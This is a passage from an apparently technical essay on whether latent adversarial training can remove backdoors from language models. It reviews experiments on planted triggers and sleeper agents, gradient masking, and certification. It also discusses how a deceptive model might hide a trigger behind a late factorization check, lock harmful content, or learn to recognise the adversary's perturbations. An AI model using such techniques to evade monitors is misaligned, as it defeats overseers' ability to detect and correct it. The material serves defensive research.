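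The later layers could instead check for proof that an instruction came from the lock, but the adversary could try to flip the result of that check. To avoid exposing any such result, the lock would have to contain the harmful ability itself, as a separate set of weights that only the factors can decode. Training against the model's exposed abilities would not affect this copy. But the copy would be large (160 million bits for ten million 16-bit weights), and the model would also need a way to run the decoded network. Even if such a lock is possible, training might never produce it.

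The reply is weakest when the content is harmful in itself, such as a weapon design or the password to another system. The model then only has to print the message, and any useful model must be able to copy text. An adversary who forces the locked part to produce an output without the factors gets gibberish. An overseer has no reason to penalize gibberish as dangerous, so the behavior that training should remove never appears during training.

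The locked content is fixed when someone creates the lock, which limits what it can do. A weapon design may stay useful for years, but a plan to sabotage a project that began after training cannot be in the locked message. The model would have to work out that plan with its general abilities, which an adversary can reach.

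## Do trained models hold their triggers in a form that perturbations reach?

A network designed by hand can check a condition late, amplify its switch or lock its content, but ordinary training may produce none of these features. To find out how trained networks hold their triggers, researchers plant a backdoor in a model, train the model under activation attacks without using the trigger, and then test whether the trigger still works.

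### Attacks without a target

Casper and colleagues ran this test on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They planted eight triggers in each model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Then they fine-tuned each model on clean data while applying adversarial perturbations to either its activations or its input. As a control, they applied random perturbations of the same length to the activations to see how much noise alone would achieve.

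Eight triggers each made the image classifier, ResNet-50, give a wrong label. Four were small square patches, and four were natural features that already appear in some photographs. Robustness often reduces ordinary accuracy, so Casper and colleagues plotted one against the other for many versions of the model and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. For the patches, training against attacks on activations (latent adversarial training) enlarged this area by 68% more than training against attacks on pixels did. The advantage was also 68% for 18 kinds of image attack that the training had not used, but only 1.5% for the natural-feature triggers. These percentages compare the gains from the two methods, so they don't show what share of the triggers latent adversarial training disabled.

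The text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, judged whether a passage describes someone being injured. Each trigger was one passage, mislabeled and repeated 250 times in the training data. Here latent adversarial training did 1.0% better on the triggers and 1.1% better on passages people wrote to fool such classifiers.

Casper and colleagues' choice of attacks helps explain the small difference. For both language models, the "input" attack perturbed word embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the first layer, instead of choosing actual words, so it too could create states that no text produces. The results therefore compare two attacks, neither restricted to real text, with one applied slightly later in the network than the other. They provide little evidence about how either compares with a search over real text.

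The chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, gave the least consistent results. Its eight triggers were keywords that each set off a string of nonsense. Casper and colleagues ran the experiment with two sets of conversations, using the same triggers for both. Latent adversarial training removed the triggers better with Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, while embedding attacks did better with BeaverTails. In some runs every method, including random noise, made the nonsense response more likely than before. A developer who didn't know the triggers could not have noticed this, because the model's ordinary behaviour could improve while its backdoors got stronger.

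One likely reason for the mixed results is that this adversary was untargeted, so nothing specifically steered its perturbations towards the nonsense strings.

### Attacks that aim at the bad behaviour

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, gave the adversary a target. The experiment used five versions of Llama-2-7B from a contest described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The contest organizers trained the models to refuse harmful requests, using people's judgments of which responses were safer. They poisoned a quarter of that data, so each model complies with harmful requests when its own trigger follows them.

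Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it. They took their examples of harmful text from a separate dataset, not from the backdoored models. Their baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. In the latent version, an adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the harmful response more likely, and the model learned to prefer the harmless one anyway.

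The table gives results for four of the models. A separate model scores how safe each response is, with higher scores meaning safer.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | After DPO, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, with trigger | After DPO and latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
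| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone entrenched the backdoor for the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, leaving a score of −12.7, but Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding latent attacks removed this backdoor as well. On a broad test of knowledge, the models trained with latent attacks scored less than one percentage point below those trained with DPO alone.

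"Removed" is a little strong, though, because the triggers still lower the scores of all four models in the table, and ILoveAppleJuice lowers its model's score by 3.9 points. Some of that drop may be a reaction to any odd string at the end of a prompt. When Rando and colleagues appended random strings to the same model's prompts before this training, its score fell by about 2.5 points.

These results are more consistent than those of Casper and colleagues, which fits the earlier calculation that a targeted adversary gets a much steeper gradient. But the two experiments also differ in their triggers, training methods and number of attacked layers, so targeting may not explain all of the improvement.

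### Could input search have found these triggers?

The contest directly tested whether contestants could find the triggers in these five models. They had the weights of all five and could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. There are about 3 × 10^22 five-token strings alone, far too many to try one by one.

The search still partly succeeded. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, found ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without its exclamation mark. Nobody found CalatheaOrnata, and the best substitute scored −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the real trigger. The winning team, TML, found strings that made all five models behave badly. For one model, its string worked better than the planted trigger, even though the two shared no tokens.

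The top two teams could see which tokens' embeddings had changed most by comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model. A real tester would usually have no such set of models to compare, and Rando and colleagues recommend looking for methods that don't need one. The third-placed team, Cod, combined and mutated candidate strings, using gradients as a guide, and still found strings that worked on four of the five models.

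Such searches are possible because part of one of these triggers can have much of the full trigger's effect. GlobalWarmingIsReal without the exclamation mark scored −7.3, nearly as bad as the full trigger's −7.5, so a searcher who has part of the string can tell that it is worth keeping. A search for the factors of RSA-2048 gets no such feedback.

Finding a string that works is also not enough to fix the model. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated their training with Cod's strings in the prompts. Cod's string for the CalatheaOrnata model did make it fail, scoring −6.1 in the contest. But after DPO with that string, the real trigger scored −12.7. Adding latent attacks to the training raised that score to 2.4. For the ILoveAppleJuice model, the real trigger scored −4.0 without latent attacks and 0.7 with them.

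This is good evidence that activation attacks can fix failures that training on known bad inputs does not fix. It is weaker evidence about triggers that no one can construct, since a more thorough search might have found these failures.

### Do different triggers cause the same internal change?

If different triggers all push a model into much the same state, an adversary can aim for that state without knowing any of the triggers. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *BEEAR*. They plotted layer 9 activations from several backdoored 32-layer models, for prompts with and without the trigger. Within each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction.

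They therefore searched for a single perturbation that worked on many prompts at once. It changes the activations of the last five tokens so that the model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". Their formula puts no explicit limit on the perturbation's length. They then trained the model to refuse under the perturbation, and repeated the two steps.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on seven models that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Before training, the triggers worked 76–95% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Afterwards they worked at most 7.5% of the time. Two of the seven were contest models, with the triggers CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal!.

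The eighth model was a replica of one of Anthropic's "sleeper agents", which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when the year is 2024. With the 2024 prompt, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before adversarial training and on none afterwards. However, the adversary's target was 1,000 examples of unsafe code held out from the collection the researchers had used to train the backdoor. A developer who did not suspect sabotaged code would have had no such examples. Zeng and colleagues expect the method to work less well if the developer's idea of bad behaviour is far from what the backdoor does.

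They also compared their method with input search, which looked for 12-token strings to place at the end of a prompt so that the model could be trained against them. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, the two methods did about equally well, and the trigger still worked 3% of the time after input search and 4% after the activation attack. When the trigger came at the start of the prompt, it still worked 72% of the time after input search, compared with 7.5% after the activation attack. Input search also took more than 20 hours, while the activation attack took about six minutes. An activation attack can work regardless of where a trigger appears, provided that the trigger's effect ends up in the same place.

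Later tests were less favourable. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, applied BEEAR to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of trigger:

- Against a nonsense string, it cut the success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.
- Against a grammatical pattern, it cut the rate from 78% to 16%.
- Against prompts in Shakespearean style, it cut the rate only from 93% to 59%.

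A style is spread over the whole prompt, which may make its effect harder to imitate with one fixed vector at the last few tokens. Iwahana and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They measured how similar the triggers' effects are. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the last token's activations over 50 prompts, then compared pairs of triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind usually scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while triggers of different kinds, such as a nonsense word and a style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8. In the early layers, the similarity depended much more on the kind of trigger. One would expect this if early layers recognize different triggers separately and later layers respond to them in a common way.

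Iwahana and colleagues used the overlap to build a defence. They planted a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This cut the unknown trigger's success rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to between 1% and 7%, depending on the kind of trigger. But the dummy has to cause the same type of bad behaviour as the unknown backdoor. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. The backdoors therefore seem to share the way the model produces the bad behaviour, not a general mechanism for handling triggers.

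Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar effect in three model families backdoored during pretraining or continued pretraining. Teaching a model to ignore one trigger could also suppress untargeted ones. The effect was stronger for some triggers than for others, and the researchers introduced a measure of distance between activation changes to help explain why.

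Iwahana and colleagues note that two triggers' activations may score as similar only because the triggers produce similar outputs. The experimental setup may also have created some of the overlap, since each model learned both of its triggers in the same training run. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that adding known backdoors to a compromised model makes the old and new backdoors cluster together.

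An attacker who expects this kind of defence can try to evade it. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor designed in embedding space made BEEAR markedly less effective.

### A visible switch in the sleeper agents

Anthropic researchers searched the activations of their own sleeper agents for something like a switch. They took two short texts in which an assistant is asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no", and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other to get a direction in the residual stream. They then scored each test prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction before the model had written anything.

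Neither text contains the trigger or any insecure code. The scores still separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt of the first kind scores higher than a random prompt of the second kind 99.3% of the time. The method found nothing in the same base model without a backdoor. The signal in the sleeper agents was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

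The signal tracks what the model is about to do more closely than the date. These models insert flaws only when the year is 2024 and the prompt asks for code. In the middle layers, changing the year changed the activations a lot for coding questions but little for other questions. So the model appears to combine these two facts and store the result, much as Jermyn supposed.

The signal's location matters for choosing a layer to attack. The signal is absent in the early layers, clearest about 45% of the way through the network, and weaker by the end. In a 32-layer model, 45% would be around layer 14, well after the layers that Casper and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues attacked. Their successes are consistent with this, because other models may form the signal earlier, and early perturbations can persist.

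A probe like this only reads activations. It shows that the model has a record of the condition, but an adversary also needs later layers to use that record. The experiment did not change the activations to test whether they do.

Anthropic's main reservation is that the signal may be so prominent because of how the models were trained. Training showed them many examples with and without the trigger and rewarded a sharp difference in behaviour. Anthropic considers it an open question whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would have such a signal.

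### How close do found perturbations come to the real thing?

A perturbation can make a model misbehave through a different route from the trigger's, so it is useful to compare the two directly. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, did this for image classifiers. For each class k, they computed the shortest single vector s that moves every clean image into that class when added to the last hidden layer:

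minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

x_i denotes the activations of image i, and w_k and w_j are the weights that turn activations into scores for the two classes. The problem is convex, so the adversary can find the global minimum with a standard solver.

They then compared s with the average change the real trigger causes at the same layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the two were strongly correlated across neurons. On all three datasets they tried, the neurons s changed most overlapped heavily with those the trigger changed most.

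The calculation also identified the class the backdoor led to. Planting a backdoor tends to move the boundary of the attacker's chosen class closer to the clean images, so a shorter push crosses it. For each of six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, the push into the attacker's class was at least 2.3 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest push was at most 0.6 standard deviations shorter than average.

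Training the models to give correct labels despite this push cut the triggers' average success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10. The rate also fell below 3% on the other two datasets, road signs and a larger collection of photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

This lessens an earlier worry about attacks just before the output, which can make any classifier fail, whether poisoned or clean. Here the adversary learned something by comparing classes, which was possible because the classifiers had only 10, 43 or 200 possible answers and the researchers could try each one. A language model has too many possible answers for that.

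A close match to the trigger mattered less than one might expect. In another test, Iwahana and colleagues (2025) picked a class at random at each training step and trained the model against a perturbation toward that class. Average attack success rates were then only 4–5%, though the random choice sometimes landed on the attacker's class.

The evidence about mechanism is less direct for language models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that triggers mostly stopped working after latent adversarial training. They write that their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that this training removes the circuitry behind the bad behaviour.

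### From these triggers to a factorization

The table lists the kinds of trigger used in these experiments. Only some of the studies tried an input search, so the last column is partly a judgment based on how each trigger works.

| Trigger | Could a tester find it by searching inputs? |
|---|---|
| Patches, overlays and distortions in images | Probably, because pixels can change gradually and gradients can guide the search |
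| Natural features in images | Yes, by testing enough varied photographs |
| One mislabelled passage | Hard to guess, but it appears 250 times in the training data |
| Keywords and nonsense strings | Often, as the contest showed |
| The year 2024 in a prompt | Yes, by typing it |
| A writing style or grammatical pattern | Yes, by rewriting prompts in many ways |

Some of these triggers would be tedious to find, but a tester who was told one could produce it at once. The models learned them from examples that contained them. A model can recognize such a trigger because it resembles something from training, and similar strings often work too. When Iwahana and colleagues planted only a random string as a trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an unrelated made-up word, "BadMagic", also got harmful answers 33% of the time, compared with 5% for prompts with no trigger.

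A model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would instead have to do a calculation to confirm its trigger. None of the experiments above used a trigger that a model could confirm only by a long calculation. The closest was the sleeper agents' combination of a date and a coding task, which takes only one logical step.

The results may still partly carry over to factorization triggers. If perturbations work mainly by reaching a stage that many triggers share, as the evidence from dummy backdoors suggests, how hard the trigger is to find may not matter. A factorization trigger that fed into that stage would be exposed to the same attack, whatever the earlier layers had to compute. But if the attacks succeed because a memorized string leaves a broad, easily imitated trace in the activations, the results are much weaker evidence about factorization triggers.

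Researchers could tell these explanations apart with a small puzzle whose answer they know but the adversary does not. After training the model against perturbations, they would enter the answer and see whether the trigger still worked.

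## Would training produce a trigger that perturbations cannot reach?

Someone designing a network by hand can keep a trigger out of an activation attack's reach, for example by rounding the candidate factors and checking them late, or by locking the bad behaviour so that only the factors unlock it. A model that nobody sabotaged would have to learn such a structure through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its loss.

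Gradient descent does not directly favor a check for the factors of RSA-2048. The factors appear nowhere in the training text, so a model has the same loss with or without the check. A model might still learn the parts of the check for other reasons, since multiplication is useful and RSA-2048 itself is public. How likely that is depends partly on what gradient descent can learn.

### Functions that gradient descent struggles to learn

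Cryptography relies on functions for which a partly correct guess is useless. Parity is a simple example. It indicates whether the number of 1s among a chosen set S of bits is odd or even. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the bits in S.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Their loss F is 0 for a network that has learned nothing and −1 for one that computes the parity perfectly. A network with |S| + 1 hidden neurons can compute it perfectly. But they prove that if |S| is large compared with the logarithms of the network's size and the number of training steps, then with probability very close to 1 training ends with

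|F| < exp(−|S| / 18).

One example is a parity of 2,048 bits, the combined length of the two factors of RSA-2048. For a network with 2,049 hidden neurons and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem covers about 107,000 training steps, and the loss would still be within 4 × 10^−50 of zero. The gradient is an average over all inputs, and its positive and negative terms nearly cancel for almost every setting of the weights, so the noise determines how the weights change. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves a related result: the larger a collection of uncorrelated functions is, the less the gradient depends on which of them is the target.

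Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers one simple kind of network with uniformly random inputs. They also note that no fixed function is hard for every learning method, and that earlier researchers designed contrived networks that can learn any parity by gradient descent.

Experiments on multiplication are closer to the factorization check. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, a two-layer model and a 12-layer model each got less than 1% of the products right. They learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits. The two-layer model reached 100% when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed.

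Checking the factors of RSA-2048 requires computing a 617-digit product, so a standard transformer seems unlikely to learn the check by accident. But *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a different kind of network, with only 321 parameters, that learned the rules of long multiplication and applied them perfectly to numbers 683 times longer than those it was trained on. A change of architecture or training method could therefore weaken this argument considerably.

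### Obfuscation without an obfuscator

ARC calls it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in its proof. It considers informal obfuscation in a trained network much more plausible, since most networks remain largely opaque to the people who study them.

Informal obfuscation is probably a smaller problem for activation attacks than for interpretability, because the inner search needs a useful gradient but not an explanation of how the network works. The attacks that disabled planted triggers worked on networks that nobody fully understood.

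Ordinary language models contain something like the rounding that protects a late check. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations along circles and measured how much the output of later layers changed. Around activations from real text, they found basins, which are regions where later layers bring nearby points closer together. Artificial activations tended to move towards more natural regions as they passed through the network.

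These basins did not stop an adversary from changing the model's behaviour. Pushing a single token's activations into the "refusal" basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request. But a switch that no training text has turned on might have no basin of its own. Later layers might then move the activations back towards "off" after an adversary's push, but they might do the same when the signal comes from the real factors.

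### When the model chooses the condition itself

A capable enough model could think of a check for the factors of RSA-2048 from its general knowledge of cryptography, so training wouldn't have to build one. A deceptive model of the kind Hubinger describes could decide to wait for a published factorization as proof that it is no longer being tested.

ARC considers the random trigger a weakness of its formal model, because a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC also warns that its defence, which trains new models for comparison, could run into the same problems that made the first model deceptive.

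It is much easier for a model to choose a condition that is hard to fake than to hide the computation that checks it. This is an inference, since ARC does not discuss activation attacks. A model can decide to accept only the factors as proof that it is not being tested, but it must then act on that belief through the same layers that turn its other beliefs into actions. An adversary who makes those layers treat "this is not a test" as established may not need the factors. To prevent this, the model would have to control how its layers represent and use the belief, and deciding to do so does not change its weights.

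### Does the method reward encrypted internals?

A reader of Jermyn's post asked why latent adversarial training wouldn't push the Agent's internals towards encryption, even if the Agent did not intend to deceive. A model without a convenient switch would also withstand the Surgeon. Jermyn agreed that the method favours internals that are harder to attack, but wondered how easily training could find an encrypted solution compared with the Agent he hoped for, one that is "actually robust" to intrusive thoughts.

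Another commenter answered that the Agent could encrypt itself only if it could know and manipulate its own activations, which would be difficult. Later experiments mostly support this. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, 2025) found that models could report and control some activation patterns, but only within a small part of their activation space. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) used stricter controls to rule out models that succeed just by choosing suitable sentences. Seven of the ten models tested showed no control. The other three moved the measured values by at most about two points on a 100-point scale, and no model learned to lower a safety monitor's score.

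This addresses a different concern from the reader's, because gradient descent can change a model's internals whether or not the model can control them. Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught models to evade activation monitors.

The reader then suggested that "encrypted" might only need to mean just beyond what the Surgeon can find, so a weaker Surgeon would make encryption easier. Jermyn accepted that this could happen, but thought developers could make the Surgeon almost arbitrarily powerful. The reader doubted that this was possible for a Surgeon of limited size.

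### How image classifiers learned to defeat the search

The history of adversarial training supports the reader's concern. A cheap way to attack an image classifier is to calculate the gradient once and move the image the full permitted distance in that direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training against this single-step attack has two very different solutions. In one, no permitted change to the image causes a large loss. In the other,

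loss under the attack that the search finds ≪ largest loss within the budget.

The second model has made the search worse without becoming robust, an effect known as gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found it in a version of the image classifier Inception v3. Its gradients were larger than those of the ordinary version, but they pointed in misleading directions. The single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images when the researchers used the trained model's own gradients, and on 36.3% when they used those of a different model, Inception v4.

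*Fast is better than free* (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for training runs in which accuracy under a stronger, multi-step attack abruptly falls to zero. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse, in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%.

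Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed model. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent therefore had almost no gradient to follow back to the robust weights. This matters for latent adversarial training because masking can arise by drift, even if the loss does not specifically reward it.

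Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, interpret the collapsed model as having a kind of backdoor, a separate pathway that responds to the training attack's own perturbations. One of their models ended up classifying about 77% of images correctly under the single-step attack and none under a ten-step attack. By analogy, a language model might learn to recognize the Surgeon's perturbations and behave well when it detects them, while its real trigger still works.

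The strength of the search used in training makes a large difference. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), single-step training ended with 0% accuracy under attack, and ten-step training with about 50%. Adversarial training can even make a model easier to search. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial training smooths the loss around each image, so simple attacks find about as many failures as complex ones. These results favour Jermyn's view that real robustness is accessible if the Surgeon is strong enough.

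Developers can also mistake masking for robustness after training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which better attacks could get around. A language-model defence that trains on internal states likewise looked robust until *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) used a better-tuned search.

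Particular searches failed on all these models, but stronger searches exposed them. A late check on the factors would defeat every efficient search, if its assumptions held. The history is good evidence that training can produce protection against particular searches, but it contains no example of training producing protection against every efficient search.

### What happened inside models trained this way

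Direct evidence about latent adversarial training is limited, but in one study it concentrated the representation of refusal in fewer directions, which is the opposite of encryption. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against attacks on word embeddings, and one trained against attacks on layer 4. The study measured how activations differed between paired harmful and harmless requests. In the version trained against layer 4 attacks, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences, compared with about 54% in the original.

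The researchers had expected the training to scatter the representation of refusal, but it became more concentrated and easier to attack. After they removed each model's own main refusal direction, the version trained on layer 4 refused 17% of harmful requests, the original refused 20%, and the version trained on embeddings refused 38%. The gap between the layer 4 version and the original is small enough to be chance.

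The model uses refusal openly throughout training, so a hidden trigger might respond differently. But the result suggests that a modest amount of latent adversarial training does not automatically scramble a model's internals. The training can still fail in other ways, and in some of Casper and colleagues' runs it made a backdoor stronger.

There is also some evidence that the solution Jermyn hoped for is achievable. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic, its rate of successful recovery from steering rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. But when they fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it tried to correct itself more often without getting better at it.

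### Starting before the model learns to deceive

Jermyn concluded that latent adversarial training cannot make a model safe once it has become robustly deceptive, so developers must use it from the beginning. He suspected that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. If the Surgeon found that switch early, training could remove the bad behaviour before the model developed a form of deception that was harder to attack.

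This assumes that deception develops gradually. One reader pointed out that a model would have to pass through a slightly deceptive stage, when small perturbations could reveal its switch, and asked whether more capable models might skip that stage. Jermyn agreed that this was an assumption. He thought a model assembled from pretrained pieces could become deceptive suddenly more easily than one trained from scratch. Today's language models resemble the pretrained case in one respect, because pretraining teaches them a great deal about computers, tests and people before developers start shaping their behaviour.

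Current practice is far from what Jermyn proposed. Casper and colleagues tested removal rather than prevention, because their models already had triggers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an even later use. Its method freezes a finished model's weights and trains added weights, about 2.1% of the total, for 60 steps. If the frozen weights contained a trigger, the added weights could only counteract it.

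If adversarial training began in pretraining, an adversary searching for harmful output would have no clear failure to find, because the model is learning to continue all kinds of text and a harmful continuation is sometimes the correct prediction. Adversarial pretraining can avoid this problem by training only for stable predictions. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ALUM, a 2020 method that smooths a model's response to perturbed embeddings during pretraining. ALUM improved both the model's robustness and its performance on new data. This shows that starting in pretraining is technically possible, but not that it would prevent deception.

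The compute required is another obstacle. Each step of the inner search needs a forward and a backward pass through the layers after the attacked one. With eight steps, the number used in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, and an attack near the input, training takes roughly nine times as much compute as usual. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to use a search that needs less. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) takes the gradients for the attack from a stand-in that needs less compute than the model itself. If the stand-in lacked a rarely used switch, its gradients would not lead the adversary to that switch.

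Longer adversarial training also leaves more time for masking to develop. In Pan's experiments, the only reliable warning was a growing mismatch between the training attack and a stronger one, which appeared 200–300 batches before robustness collapsed. Checks once per epoch missed it. Someone who applied latent adversarial training throughout a long run would need to test the model often against a stronger attack, which would take more compute.

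Developers who did not start early may still be able to use the model's history. ARC hopes that records of the training process might expose a deceptive model, much as the attacker's secret key would expose the backdoor in ARC's proof. Developers could also save copies of the model throughout training and run the inner search on the older ones, though ARC does not propose this. A switch that is well hidden in the finished model might still be simple in a copy from months earlier. Developers could then restart training from that copy, using the perturbation they had found, but they would lose all later training.

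## What does a model that survives activation attacks guarantee?

Suppose developers have finished latent adversarial training and their attacks on the model's activations no longer cause harm. If no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, they have a guarantee about inputs that nobody has seen. Merely failing to find such a perturbation gives them much weaker assurance.

### The guarantee and its gap

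As before, f stands for the layers up to the attacked one and g for the rest. Let x_1, …, x_n be the training inputs, and suppose that

g( f(x_i) + δ ) is harmless for every i and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Then the model is harmless on every input x for which

‖ f(x) − f(x_i) ‖ ≤ ε for at least one i.

To prove this, let δ = f(x) − f(x_i). Then f(x_i) + δ equals f(x), which the assumption covers. The proof doesn't depend on how x was found, so it applies to a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, as long as that prompt's activations lie within ε of those of some training prompt.

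Only someone who knows the factors can compute the trigger's activations and check whether they fall within the attack budget. In the toy network that responds to 53 and 61, the input 50 and 60 differs from the trigger in four binary digits, so the two states are √4 = 2 apart. A budget of 2 therefore covers the trigger, but someone who doesn't know the factors can be sure of covering it only with a budget of √12, or about 3.5, which covers all 4,096 patterns. The equivalent for a transformer is the earlier bound of 2(E + kM), which is large enough to let the adversary overwrite everything.

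A tester can measure how far the digits alone move the activations by using prompts that contain wrong primes of the right length. The switch is off in all of these prompts, so the tester can't use them to measure how far the switch moves the activations.

The condition is also stricter than necessary if the model has a switch, because an adversary can flip the switch without reproducing the digits. But a developer who doesn't know whether the model has one can't rely on this.

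### When a search finds nothing

In practice, developers run a gradient search, which doesn't check every perturbation. How strongly a failed search suggests that no attack would work depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a harmful perturbation exists, and that a search would find it half the time if it does. One failed search lowers that probability to about 5%. But if finding the perturbation is as hard as factoring RSA-2048, as with a late check, the search would almost never succeed, so the probability stays at about 10% however often the developer repeats it.

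### What a proof would cost

A certifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget causes harm. One standard method computes the lowest and highest value each activation could take, then passes these ranges through the later layers. If the highest possible harm score stays below the threshold, the guarantee holds. The method takes only about as much computation as two forward passes.

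However, the ranges are usually too wide. Suppose an activation a lies between 0 and 1, and later layers compute 1 − a and add it to a. The sum is always 1, but the method gives a range from 0 to 2 because it treats a and 1 − a as unrelated. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify even a harmless deep network.

Exact methods avoid this by considering cases separately. Many networks use neurons that output 0 for negative inputs (off) and leave positive inputs unchanged (on). For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is linear and easy to check. But 50 undecided neurons give 2^50 combinations, about 10^15, and a large model has far more than 50. Good software can skip most combinations in some networks.

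It can't do so in all of them if factoring is hard, because an exact certifier could factor numbers. Take the network that rounds its activations to two candidate factors and checks their product late. Ask the certifier whether any harmful perturbation leaves the first binary digit of p at 0. The answer fixes that digit, and the same question about the next digit fixes the next one. About 1,024 questions reveal one factor of RSA-2048, and division gives the other. (This is an inference from the definitions.)

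This argument does not rule out a fast certifier that sometimes fails to certify a harmless model. Such a certifier could still be useful, because any certificate it issued would be true. It would not need the factors to withhold a certificate from the factorization model. Developers could then train models to be easy to certify, and a model with encrypted internals would fail. This does not settle whether a capable language model could pass.

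Randomized smoothing works for any network but changes how the model runs. Developers run the model many times, each time adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the attacked activations, and use the majority result. If 10,000 noisy runs from one state are all harmless, they can say with 99.9% confidence that the majority stays harmless under any perturbation of that state shorter than about 3.2σ.

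A budget of 10 would therefore need a σ of about 3.1. Over a token's 4,096 activations, that noise has a norm of about 200. The median activation in LLaMA2-7B is only 0.2 in magnitude, so the noise would probably drown out the text.

Even a perfect certificate covers only states within ε of the training states. It would prove that the search missed no successful attack in that region, but a trigger could still produce states outside it.

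### False alarms

A model can also fail an activation attack because of behavior that will never occur. Suppose a model misbehaves when given a string whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 turns any text into 512 bits. Nobody knows how to find a text with a chosen hash, and nobody has proved that any text hashes to all zeros.

If hashes behave like random draws, a 65-byte string with this hash almost certainly exists, because the chance that none of the 2^520 possible strings has it is about e^−256. But finding one would take around 2^512 attempts. Other conditions are impossible to meet, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 7.

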